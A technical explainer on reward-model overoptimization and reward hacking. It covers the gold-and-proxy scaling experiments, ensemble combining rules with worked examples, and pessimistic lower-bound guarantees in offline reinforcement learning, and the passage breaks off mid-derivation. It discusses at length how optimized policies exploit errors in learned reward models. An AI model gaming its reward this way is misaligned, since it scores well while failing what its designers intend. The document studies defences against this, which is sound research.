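# Ensembles and uncertainty penalties against exploitation of learned reward and value models

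## How optimization exploits errors in a learned score

Many machine-learning systems improve by searching for the outputs or actions that a second, learned model scores highest. This second model may be a *reward model*, which scores how good an output is, such as a chatbot's answer, or a *value function*, which estimates how much reward will follow from an action. Its score only approximates the *true reward*, meaning what the designers actually want, so a search for high scores tends to find outputs that the model overrates. In *overoptimization*, the learned score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting the reward model's errors.

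One defence is to estimate how uncertain the model is about each output and lower the score when uncertainty is high. The estimate usually comes from an *ensemble*, several models trained for the same task. When their scores disagree, at least one must be wrong. Whether this penalty helps depends on how the models produce their scores and how a search affects the errors in them.

### Learning a score from comparisons

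Reward models for language systems mostly learn from pairs. An annotator reads a prompt x and two answers, y and y′, and marks the better one. The reward model r gives each answer a single number, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, converts the difference between two numbers into a probability:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

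The sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer). Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and developers fix it by convention.

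Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took a language model already trained to summarize Reddit posts, added an output layer that produces one number, and trained the resulting reward model on human comparisons of summaries. On news articles, which the comparisons had not covered, the larger of their reward models agreed with the labelers 66.5 percent of the time, while the labelers agreed with one another 66.9 percent of the time. By that measure the model judged summaries about as well as another person would, but average agreement on typical summaries is little evidence of its accuracy on the summaries that an intensive search for high scores would find.

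Value functions come from reinforcement learning, where a *policy* (the system being optimized) takes a series of actions and the reward may arrive much later. The common form is the Q-function, Q(s, a), a learned estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. A robot controller that picks the action with the highest Q, like a chatbot that returns its highest-scored answer, can end up choosing an option because its score is mistakenly high.

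### Two ways of optimizing the score

The simpler method is *best-of-n*: sample n answers, score them all, keep the highest. Nobody retrains anything, yet the procedure as a whole behaves like a new policy, and researchers want to know how far it has moved from the old one. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. For best-of-n the standard formula is

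KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Each possible answer has a rank u by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random answer's rank is uniform over that range, while the rank of the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). The policy's distance from its start is the average logarithm of that density over the winning answers. The factor n contributes log n to this average, and the factor u^(n−1) contributes −(n − 1)/n. The distance is about 1.8 nats for 16 samples and only about 5.9 nats for 1,000.

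The formula assumes that no answer turns up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is in general only an upper bound. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the true distance never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n grows. The formula is close to exact for long answers, where repeats are rare.

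The other method is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a *KL penalty*, a cost on how far the policy's output distribution moves from its starting point, so that training maximizes

average r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The policy that exactly maximizes this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Because the reward is in the exponent, an answer that the reward model overrates by 5β becomes about 148 times too likely relative to one that the model scores correctly.

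Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The second purpose already makes the penalty a defence against exploitation, but a blunt one. The penalty is the same for a move toward answers that the reward model scores accurately as for an equally large move toward answers that it scores inaccurately.

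### The optimizer's curse

Even if every score is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true value plus a random error that averages zero, the highest score will be too high on average, because options with errors that raise their scores are more likely to rank first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and studied it in business decisions, where analysts rank projects by estimated value and the chosen project then falls short of its estimate. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) links the same mathematics to a closely related effect in auctions, the winner's curse, in which the contractor who wins with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the costs.

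With three options of equal true value and normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With thirty options, the excess is about 2, according to the explainer *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Differences in true value reduce the excess, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007), made after a reader noticed an error in the simulation, gives an average excess of 0.54 instead of 0.22 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart.

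If errors are equally large for every option, the highest-scoring option tends to be worse than its score, but it is still the best bet. Unequal errors do more damage. For example, a model might score a hundred candidate answers. Ninety are ordinary, with a true value of 0 and an error spread (standard deviation) of 0.2. The other ten are odd, with a true value of −1 and an error spread of 2 because the model has seen little like them. The best score among the ordinary answers will be about 0.5. The best score among the odd answers will be about 2.1, since the highest of ten draws sits roughly one and a half standard deviations above the mean of −1. An odd answer gets the highest score about 92 percent of the time.

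So the search returns an answer worth about −0.92 on average, while picking blindly from the hundred would have returned −0.1. A smaller search does less harm. With nine ordinary answers and one odd one, the odd answer gets the highest score about a quarter of the time. Odd answers can win because the model's errors on them vary widely, even though it correctly scores them lower on average.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that combines each estimate with a prior expectation before ranking the options, giving noisier estimates less weight. With normal errors of spread s and a prior centred on 0 with spread 1, the adjusted score is the raw score divided by 1 + s². The best ordinary score falls from 0.5 to 0.48, while the best odd score falls from 2.1 to 0.42. Odd answers now win somewhat under 40 percent of the time. This is a large improvement, even though the prior is crude and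 ignores the fact that odd answers are worse. But the adjustment needs an error spread for each option, and an ordinary reward model outputs only a score.

### The gold-and-proxy experiment

Overoptimization appeared in human judgments before anyone had measured it systematically. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizing policies to different degrees against an early version of their reward model, then asked labelers to compare the results with human-written reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the labelers' preferences diverged from the model's predictions, and eventually the model's scores became negatively correlated with those preferences.

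Tracing such a curve in detail takes far more human labels than most researchers can afford. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in place of human labelers. A fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, defined the true reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair marked as preferred. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller *proxy* reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

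The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets the rate at which errors reduce it (this β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that value, where the KL distance is four times as large. Beyond that point the optimized policy is worse than the one it started from. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at n = 60,000, so it has passed at least one test outside the data used to choose it.

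Larger proxies had smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies hardly beat chance. Reinforcement learning covered much more KL distance than best-of-n, both while the gold score rose and while it fell, so KL distance is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. The KL penalty stopped the policy sooner on the same curve but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, so its effect resembled ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, it is a good reason to look for a penalty that distinguishes between the directions in which the policy moves.

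Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers that are *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the data on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The hundred-answer example has the same structure, except that its gold score doesn't rise at first. It would if the ordinary answers differed in quality, because a light search would find good ones before a heavier search reached the odd ones. Noise alone would not cause a fall in the simplest case Gao and colleagues considered, where the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise of the same size everywhere. The expected gold score of an answer then rises with its proxy score at the rate Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)), which is always positive, so more optimization would always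 bring some gain.

A rise followed by a fall is therefore common, but not the only possibility. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three others: steady improvement, immediate decline, and an early decline followed by recovery. But the rise and fall recurs in other studies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the same pattern for ordinary best-of-n as n grows.

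Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment at a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They concluded that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL distance or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The intuition is that M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M random draws improves very slowly as M grows. Under this law, ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more nats of optimization, so collecting more labels of the same kind reduces the problem slowly.

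The gold-and-proxy design has become the standard test, but its gold model is itself learned, so any error it shares with the proxy counts as a correct judgment. This weakness matters particularly for ensembles. Gao and colleagues used the same GPT-3 architecture for both models, and they name the correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to human labels.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

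Anyone designing an uncertainty penalty has to specify which kind of uncertainty to penalize. The usual distinction is between *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world or in the labels, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate it by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone might give even odds on both questions, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, while no amount of study would tell them how the coin will land.

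A reward model can be uncertain because annotators disagree or because it has seen too little data. Suppose that thousands of comparisons show annotators splitting evenly between two styles of poem. The model is right to give the styles equal scores. Now suppose that it also gives equal scores to two answers in a language it has barely seen. The Bradley-Terry probability is 50 percent in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from the scores alone.

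The penalty should depend on epistemic uncertainty, because the score may be wrong where that uncertainty is high, and a search exploits wrong scores. It can't exploit the poems' scores in this way, since they are accurate however much readers disagree. Lowering those scores would push the policy away from matters of taste without removing any error. Noisy labels do make a reward model less accurate when data are scarce, but that inaccuracy shrinks as comparisons accumulate, so it counts as epistemic.

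The distinction matters in practice because some methods report an "uncertainty" that is aleatoric rather than epistemic. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, notes that reward models which predict a mean and a variance for each answer capture aleatoric uncertainty, whereas ensembles and Bayesian methods aim to capture epistemic uncertainty.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, discounts the reward for both disagreement within an ensemble of value estimates and variability among annotators. With 10 to 30 percent annotation noise added, the method kept safety violations near zero, while the baselines' violations rose almost in proportion to the noise. This supports caution where annotators disagree, especially if some of them are flagging a danger, but it does not show that annotator disagreement identifies where the reward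 model is wrong.

Whether more data would remove epistemic uncertainty, as the textbook definition says, also depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which all the training data come from one region, the question concerns another, and the first region carries no information about the second. No amount of data from the first region helps, although a single observation from the second would answer the question. Similarly, a million more comparisons between ordinary answers may not reduce a reward model's uncertainty about unusual ones, which are where a strong search ends up.

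*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a variance term is useful only if it tracks true epistemic uncertainty. The adjustment in the hundred-answer example worked because it used the real error spreads, 0.2 and 2. If an ensemble had given a spread of 0.2 for both groups, every score would have shrunk by the same factor and the odd answers would still have won 92 percent of the time.

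## Turning disagreement into a lower score

The correction in the hundred-answer example needed an error spread for every answer, which an ensemble can estimate. If several reward models trained on the same comparisons give an answer very different scores, the comparisons don't determine how good that answer is. But an optimizer needs one score per answer, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the models' scores.

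### Five rules and three answers

Write r₁, …, r_k for the scores that k models give one answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. Mean optimization uses the average score μ. *Worst-case optimization* uses the lowest score. *Uncertainty-weighted optimization* subtracts a multiple of the variance:

μ − λσ², where σ² = (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − μ)²

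The coefficient λ sets how much disagreement lowers the score. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also tried the median score and the mean minus one standard deviation, μ − σ.

Suppose that five models score three answers to the same prompt:

- A: 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0
- B: 3.0, 2.8, 0.2, 2.9, −0.4
- C: 2.5, 2.6, 2.4, 2.5, 2.5

With λ = 0.5, the rules give these combined scores:

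| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.70 | 2.50 |
| Median | 1.00 | 2.80 | 2.50 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | −0.40 | 2.40 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 0.94 | 0.22 | 2.44 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.50 |

The mean and the median rank B above A, while the three conservative rules rank A above B. Three models score B near 2.9 and two score it near zero. The conservative rules reject a good answer if the higher scores are accurate, but the mean and the median select a bad one if the lower scores are.

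The mean only dilutes an error. When one model in five overrates an answer by 5 points, the mean rises by 1 point, and a search that can find such errors still benefits from them. The median ignores an error confined to a minority of the models, however large it is, but it doesn't reduce an error shared by a majority, which is why B gets 2.8. The minimum can't exceed the true reward as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer, which is the reason Coste and colleagues give for using it. However, a single model that underrates a good answer can cause it to be rejected.

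A larger λ makes uncertainty-weighted optimization more conservative. A and B tie at λ ≈ 0.32. A scores higher at 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n, while B scores higher, at 1.48, when λ is 0.1, which they also used. The right λ also depends on the units of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Using a multiple of the standard deviation as the penalty avoids this problem. B's standard deviation is about 23 times A's, but its variance is 550 times A's, so a variance penalty barely affects small disagreements and heavily penalizes large ones.

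Suppose C is a long, confident, wrong answer with a true value of 0.5, and all five models overrate it because they reward length. Every rule still ranks C above A. C's scores are exactly A's scores plus 1.5, so the two answers have equal variances and equal penalties, and C stays 1.5 points ahead at any λ. An answer that really is worth 2.5 could get the same five scores.

### The minimum as a hidden penalty

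Coste and colleagues count it as an advantage of the minimum that it has no coefficient to tune. It does have one in effect, and the size of the ensemble sets it. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, worked with ensembles of value functions, but the argument applies to any scores. If N scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest of them is on average about

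m − Φ⁻¹( (N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1) ) · σ

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with that probability. The multiplier is about 0.6 for two models, 1.2 for five and 3.0 for five hundred. Taking the minimum of five scores is therefore much like subtracting 1.2 standard deviations from the mean. An and colleagues read it as a *lower confidence bound*, meaning an estimate minus a multiple of its uncertainty, though whether the true value really lies above that bound is a separate matter.

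The multiplier keeps growing, though slowly, as the ensemble gets larger. Adding models to get better estimates therefore also makes the minimum a harsher rule. With the mean minus one standard deviation, adding models makes the estimate more precise and leaves the penalty roughly the same size.

### One formula behind several rules

Hahami and colleagues derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. They imagine an adversary who distorts the distribution of rewards to make an answer look as bad as possible, but who is penalized for the distortion.

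For an ensemble, the adversary chooses weights q₁, …, q_k that add up to 1. Equal weights of 1/k reproduce the mean. Moving weight to the low scorers reduces the average, but the adversary pays β times the KL divergence between the chosen weights and equal weights. The robust score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

minimum over q of Σ qᵢrᵢ + β Σ qᵢ log(k·qᵢ)

At the optimum, a small transfer of weight from one model to another can't lower the total. This requires rᵢ + β(log(k·qᵢ) + 1) to be the same for every model, so qᵢ is proportional to e^(−rᵢ/β). Write Z for the average of e^(−rᵢ/β) over the ensemble. Then log(k·qᵢ) = −rᵢ/β − log Z, and the adversary's payment comes to −Σ qᵢrᵢ − β log Z. The first part cancels the weighted average, which leaves

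robust score = −β log Z = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

E is the average over the ensemble or, more generally, over any distribution that describes what the reward might be. For B at β = 1, the adversary puts 60 percent of the weight on the model that scored −0.4, 33 percent on the one that scored 0.2, and the remaining 7 percent on the three models that gave high scores. The robust score is 0.70.

When β is very large, the penalty on distortion keeps the weights nearly equal, and the formula approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes, all the weight moves to the lowest scorer, and the formula approaches the minimum. For any positive β, the robust score is at least the minimum. It exceeds the minimum by at most β log k, because Z is an average of k positive terms and so is at least 1/k of the lowest scorer's term.

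If the rewards follow a normal distribution, E[exp(−r/β)] equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the formula reduces to

μ − σ²/(2β)

This is uncertainty-weighted optimization with λ = 1/(2β), so the λ of 0.5 used above corresponds to β = 1.

The median doesn't belong to this family. The mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation comes from a slightly different adversary, whose distortion of the weights is capped rather than penalized. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the distortion with the chi-squared divergence, which for an ensemble is the average squared difference between k·qᵢ and 1. An adversary limited to a divergence of ρ can lower the average to μ − √ρ·σ, provided that this doesn't require a negative weight. With ρ = 1, the adversary gives 48 and 40 percent of the weight to the two members that score B low, and the average falls to 0.22, the value in the table.

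Zou and colleagues also reach the entropic formula (the expression with the logarithm and exponential), though their β is the reciprocal of the one used here. They are concerned with disagreement among human raters, so their distribution describes people's tastes rather than errors in a model. The algebra is the same in both cases, so it helps to be clear about which uncertainty goes into it. The gap between an answer's mean and its robust score is its *risk premium*, which at β = 1 is 1.0 for B and 0.002 for A. Zou and colleagues add a variant in which a designer rules out every answer whose premium exceeds a cap, however high its mean.

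Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian derivation without an adversary gives this formula with the signs reversed, β log E[exp(r/β)]. Uncertainty then raises the score, so at β = 1, B gets 2.43 instead of its mean of 1.70. This happens because a policy trained with a KL penalty weights answers by the exponential of their reward, so the chance that B is excellent counts for more than the chance that it is poor. The formula alone therefore doesn't justify pessimism. The argument for it is the optimizer's curse, which makes an answer found by search more likely to be overrated than one picked at random.

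### Where the variance form goes wrong

The normal approximation works well when β is large. For B, whose scores fall into two clumps, it fails badly when β is small:

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Exact robust score of B | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −0.02 | −2.70 |
| 0.05 | 10 | −0.32 | −20.30 |

At β = 0.25, the variance form puts B at −2.7, although no model scored it below −0.4. (Hahami and colleagues divide by k − 1 instead of k when estimating variance, which would make it −3.8.) They show the same effect with ten models, eight of which score an answer highly while two don't, and note that no distribution over the ensemble's own scores can justify such a value. The adversary can reach it because a normal distribution's tail extends indefinitely. At β = 0.25, the distorted distribution for B is centred on −7.1, almost six standard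 deviations below the mean, a region about which five scores contain no information.

This can reverse an obvious ranking. If all five models score a fourth answer at −1.0, every model scores B higher than that answer, yet the variance form at β = 0.25 places B lower. A milder version appears already at λ = 0.5. If the first model's score for B rose from 3.0 to 4.0 and nothing else changed, B's combined score would fall from 0.60 to 0.46, because the variance grows faster than the mean. This happens whenever the score that rises is already more than 1/(2λ) above the average. The exact formula never behaves this way, because it gives every model a positive weight.

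Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance form as the default for small ensembles. A handful of models will often miss the low end of the distribution, so the exact formula comes out too high on average. It also becomes sensitive to a single low score when β is small, and it depends on the skew and tails of the distribution, which are even harder to estimate from five numbers than the variance is. These objections are fair when the penalty is mild. When the penalty is severe, the variance form replaces an estimate from too little data with an assumption about the tail, and B shows how much that assumption can matter. For distributions with very heavy tails, Hahami and colleagues suggest a rule based on quantiles, such as averaging only the lowest scores. The two lowest scores of B average −0.1.

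Hahami and colleagues also present λ = 1/(2β) as a way to avoid tuning λ, with β taken from the KL penalty that training already uses. This is harder to accept, because the weight of the KL penalty controls how far the policy may move, while the adversary's β controls how much to distrust the reward model. They acknowledge that the two play distinct roles and say they tie them together for simplicity. In practice the two can differ widely. Coste and colleagues trained policies with a KL weight of 0.01 and λ = 0.5. Tying the two would have set λ to 50 and given B a score of about −108.

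### Why the models need a common zero

All the rules except the mean assume that a score of 1.0 from one model means the same as a score of 1.0 from another. Bradley-Terry training doesn't ensure this, because it determines a model's scores for each prompt only up to an arbitrary constant, which can vary by model and by prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that medians and minima are meaningless if the constants differ between models.

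The A and B example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the first model's zero point for this prompt is 5 points lower, so that it scores A at −4.0 and B at −2.0. It still favors B by 2 points, so its predictions about which answer people prefer don't change.

| Rule | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Median | 1.00 | 2.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
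| Minimum | 0.90 | −0.40 | −4.00 | −2.00 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 0.94 | 0.22 | −2.00 | −1.20 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.00 | 0.60 | −2.00 | −1.10 |

The shift reverses the ranking of A and B under every rule except the mean. The three conservative rules now favor B and the median favors A, although each model still ranks the answers as it did before. The minimum is now the first model's score, and that model is one of those that score B higher. The mean's ranking stays the same because the shift lowers the mean score of every answer to this prompt by the same 1 point.

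An offset can change the variance of different answers by different amounts, so its effect doesn't cancel when answers are compared. This happens because the variance depends partly on how the offsets correlate with the models' original scores for each answer. A low offset on a model that otherwise scores B higher than the others do cancels part of the disagreement about B, but creates disagreement about A, where there was none. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that even after each model's scores are standardized across the whole dataset, differences between the models' offsets on a single prompt remain and inflate the average measured disagreement.

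Eisenstein and colleagues set the zero point of the reward scale during training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair. The penalty pulls the two scores toward opposite sides of zero. It is small enough to barely change the models' preferences, and it gives all the models the same target for the constant.

Another solution is to subtract each model's score for a reference answer to the same prompt, which cancels the constant. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) centres rewards in this way and then applies log σ(·), where σ is the sigmoid, so that further improvements to an already good answer bring diminishing returns. But if the combining rule penalizes disagreement, the reference answer never incurs a penalty, because every model gives it a centred score of exactly zero. At λ = 0.5, A gets 0 and B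 gets −0.35 if A is the reference, whereas A gets −1.75 and B gets 0 if B is the reference. The penalty now applies to uncertain departures from the reference, which is sensible if the designer would be content with the reference answer and harmful otherwise.

For best-of-n, Zou and colleagues normalize each model's scores across the candidates for each prompt. They subtract the model's average score and divide by the standard deviation, which also corrects for models that use a wider range of scores than others. This needs no reference answer, but a small set of candidates can distort it. With only A, B and C to choose from, models that score B highly have higher averages than the others, so subtracting the averages makes the models' scores for A differ too. Even without the division, uncertainty-weighted optimization at λ = 0.5 would then give A −0.85 and B −0.50, ranking the contested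 answer above A, although C would still win with 0.65. With a hundred candidates, one contested answer barely changes the averages.

### How much five scores can tell

Even with a common zero, the variance of five scores is a poor estimate of the variance across a very large ensemble. Hahami and colleagues note that, for normally distributed scores, a variance estimated from k models has a relative error of √(2/(k − 1)), which is about 71 percent for five models. If the true variance is 1, the estimate will fall between 0.12 and 2.8 in 95 percent of cases. The standard deviation has a smaller relative error of about 35 percent.

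If the variance estimate is too high, the optimizer passes over an answer that may have been good, but in a large pool it will usually find another. If the estimate is too low, an answer with an unreliable score escapes the penalty. For an answer on which a large ensemble would disagree widely, the chance that five models show less than a tenth of the true variance is about 1.7 percent, so a search through a thousand such answers would turn up about seventeen with variance underestimated this badly. Increasing λ makes these seventeen stand out more, because it lowers the other answers' scores much further. Adding models reduces the error slowly, and it takes about two hundred to bring the relative error of the variance down to 10 percent.

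## What a pessimistic lower bound guarantees

The spread of an ensemble's scores is a noisy guide to how large their error is. Theorists usually assume something stronger, that the penalty is at least as large as the error, and then ask how much a pessimistic estimate helps. For a single decision, the proof is only a few lines long.

### One decision

Write R(a) for the true reward of option a, r(a) for its learned score and Γ(a) for a margin of error. Suppose that r(a) is within Γ(a) of R(a) for every option. Then the lower bound L(a) = r(a) − Γ(a) never exceeds the true reward. Let a* be the best option and p the option with the highest lower bound:

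R(p) ≥ L(p) ≥ L(a*) = r(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ R(a*) − 2Γ(a*)

The first step holds because L never exceeds R, the second because p has the highest L, and the last because the score of a* is at most Γ(a*) below R(a*). So choosing p loses at most 2Γ(a*) compared with the best option.

Now let g be the option with the highest raw score:

R(g) ≥ r(g) − Γ(g) ≥ r(a*) − Γ(g) ≥ R(a*) − Γ(a*) − Γ(g)

The loss can reach Γ(a*) + Γ(g), and because of the optimizer's curse, g may well be the option with the most uncertain estimate.

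In the hundred-answer example, if Γ is 3.5 error spreads, the margin is 0.7 for an ordinary answer and 7 for an odd one, and there is a 95 percent chance that all hundred scores lie within their margins. If they do, picking the answer with the highest lower bound loses at most 1.4, because the best answer is an ordinary one. Picking the highest raw score can lose up to 7.7 if that score belongs to an odd answer. The actual losses are smaller. The highest lower bound is about −0.2 among ordinary answers and about −4.9 among odd ones, so the pessimistic choice is an ordinary answer and loses nothing. Picking by raw score lost 0.92 on average.

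Pessimism can also do worse than choosing by raw score. Suppose a familiar option is worth 0 with an error margin of 0.2, and an unfamiliar one is worth 5 with a margin of 3. If the model scores them 0 and 2.1, the unfamiliar option has the higher raw score. But the lower bounds are −0.2 and −0.9, so a pessimistic agent picks the familiar option and loses 5, which is within the guaranteed limit of 6. The guarantee is strong only when the best option has a small margin.

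*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) points out that the argument works for any option c, not just the best one, so the pessimistic choice is worth at least R(c) − 2Γ(c). If the best option is too unfamiliar, the pessimistic choice is still worth nearly as much as the best familiar option.

### Sequences of decisions

A treatment plan or a robot's route involves many decisions, and early ones determine which later ones arise. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extends the guarantee to such sequences of decisions in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record of past decisions and can't try new ones. Each task lasts H steps, each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the record contains K runs.

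Their algorithm, *pessimistic value iteration*, works backwards from the last step. At step h it does the following:

1. Estimate from the record the target T(s, a), which is the expected immediate reward of action a in state s plus the value already computed for the next state.
2. Subtract the margin Γ(s, a) from this estimate to get Q(s, a), and clip the result so that it lies between 0 and H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps could pay.
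3. In each state, choose the action with the highest Q and record that Q as the state's value.

The margins must form an *uncertainty quantifier*. This means that, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the random data, the estimate of T(s, a) is within Γ(s, a) of the correct value for all states, actions and steps at once. When this holds, the learned policy's loss is at most

2 · Σ E*[Γ(s, a)], summed over the H steps

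where E* is the average over the states and actions that the best policy visits.

The proof resembles the one for a single decision. The shortfall, defined as T(s, a) − Q(s, a), lies between 0 and 2Γ(s, a). Jin and colleagues show that the loss equals the total shortfall along the best policy's path, minus the total shortfall along the learned policy's path, plus a term that is never positive if the learned policy always picks the action with the highest Q. Pessimism keeps every shortfall at or above zero, so subtracting the second total cannot increase the loss. Without the penalty, shortfalls can be negative, and the learned policy tends to choose actions where they are most negative because Q overestimates their value.

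For example, if a task has ten steps and the margin is 0.05 at each step of the best path, the loss is at most 1 out of a possible 10, even if margins elsewhere are 5.

To obtain actual margins, Jin and colleagues turn to linear problems, where the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features φ(s, a). The margin is

Γ(s, a) = κ · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the record, and κ is a scale factor that grows with d and H. If every state-action pair has a feature of its own, the margin is κ/√(N + 1), where N counts how often the pair appears in the record at that step. A pair with 99 appearances has a tenth of the margin of one that never appears. Reinforcement learners that can explore often *add* the same quantity, as a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions.

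Jin and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm, there is a linear problem and a dataset on which the expected loss is at least a fixed fraction of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) summed along the best path. Pessimistic value iteration matches this limit up to the factor κ, so in the worst case no other method can do much better with the same data, though it may not be the best method for every problem.

### Coverage

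The bound is small only if the data include what the best policy does, a condition theorists call *coverage*. One measure of coverage is the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data contain that pair. If the best policy takes an action half the time and the data contain it once in a thousand decisions, the ratio is 500. Jiang and Xie's error bounds grow with the square root of this ratio, so here they are about 22 times as large as for perfectly matched data. If the data never contain the action, the ratio is infinite. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

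Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) rank coverage assumptions in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*. The strongest requires the data to include every action in every reachable state, while the weakest requires only the states and actions of one optimal policy. Without pessimism, standard guarantees need the data to cover every policy a method might choose, because the method could overrate any of them.

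That can be hopeless, as in Jiang and Xie's example of a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions at each of twenty steps, the tree has over a million paths, and whatever the data, some path has a ratio at least as large as the number of paths. Text generation has the same structure, because every sequence of words produces a different text. With pessimism, the only ratio in the bound is the one for the policy one hopes to match. The data can contain many bad decisions as long as they also contain the good ones, so the learned policy can outperform the policy that produced the data.

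A KL penalty also keeps a policy near its starting point, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) see their theory in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* as a justification for such penalties. Jiang and Xie are more sceptical because the KL divergence averages the logarithm of a probability ratio, so the ratio can become exponentially large while the penalty stays moderate. They cite work on language models in which the KL term alone did not keep policies within the data.

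### Learning from comparisons

Zhu and colleagues extended the guarantee to reward models, which learn from comparisons rather than recorded rewards. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, θ·φ(a). In a language model, the features would typically come from the pretrained network with its last layer removed. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training then gives the *maximum likelihood* estimate of the weights, θ̂.

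*Pessimistic maximum likelihood* considers all weights close enough to θ̂ to be statistically compatible with the comparisons. It then chooses the policy whose reward is highest under the least favorable of those weights. For a single prompt, this amounts to ranking answers by

L(a) = θ̂·φ(a) − κ · √(φ(a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(a))

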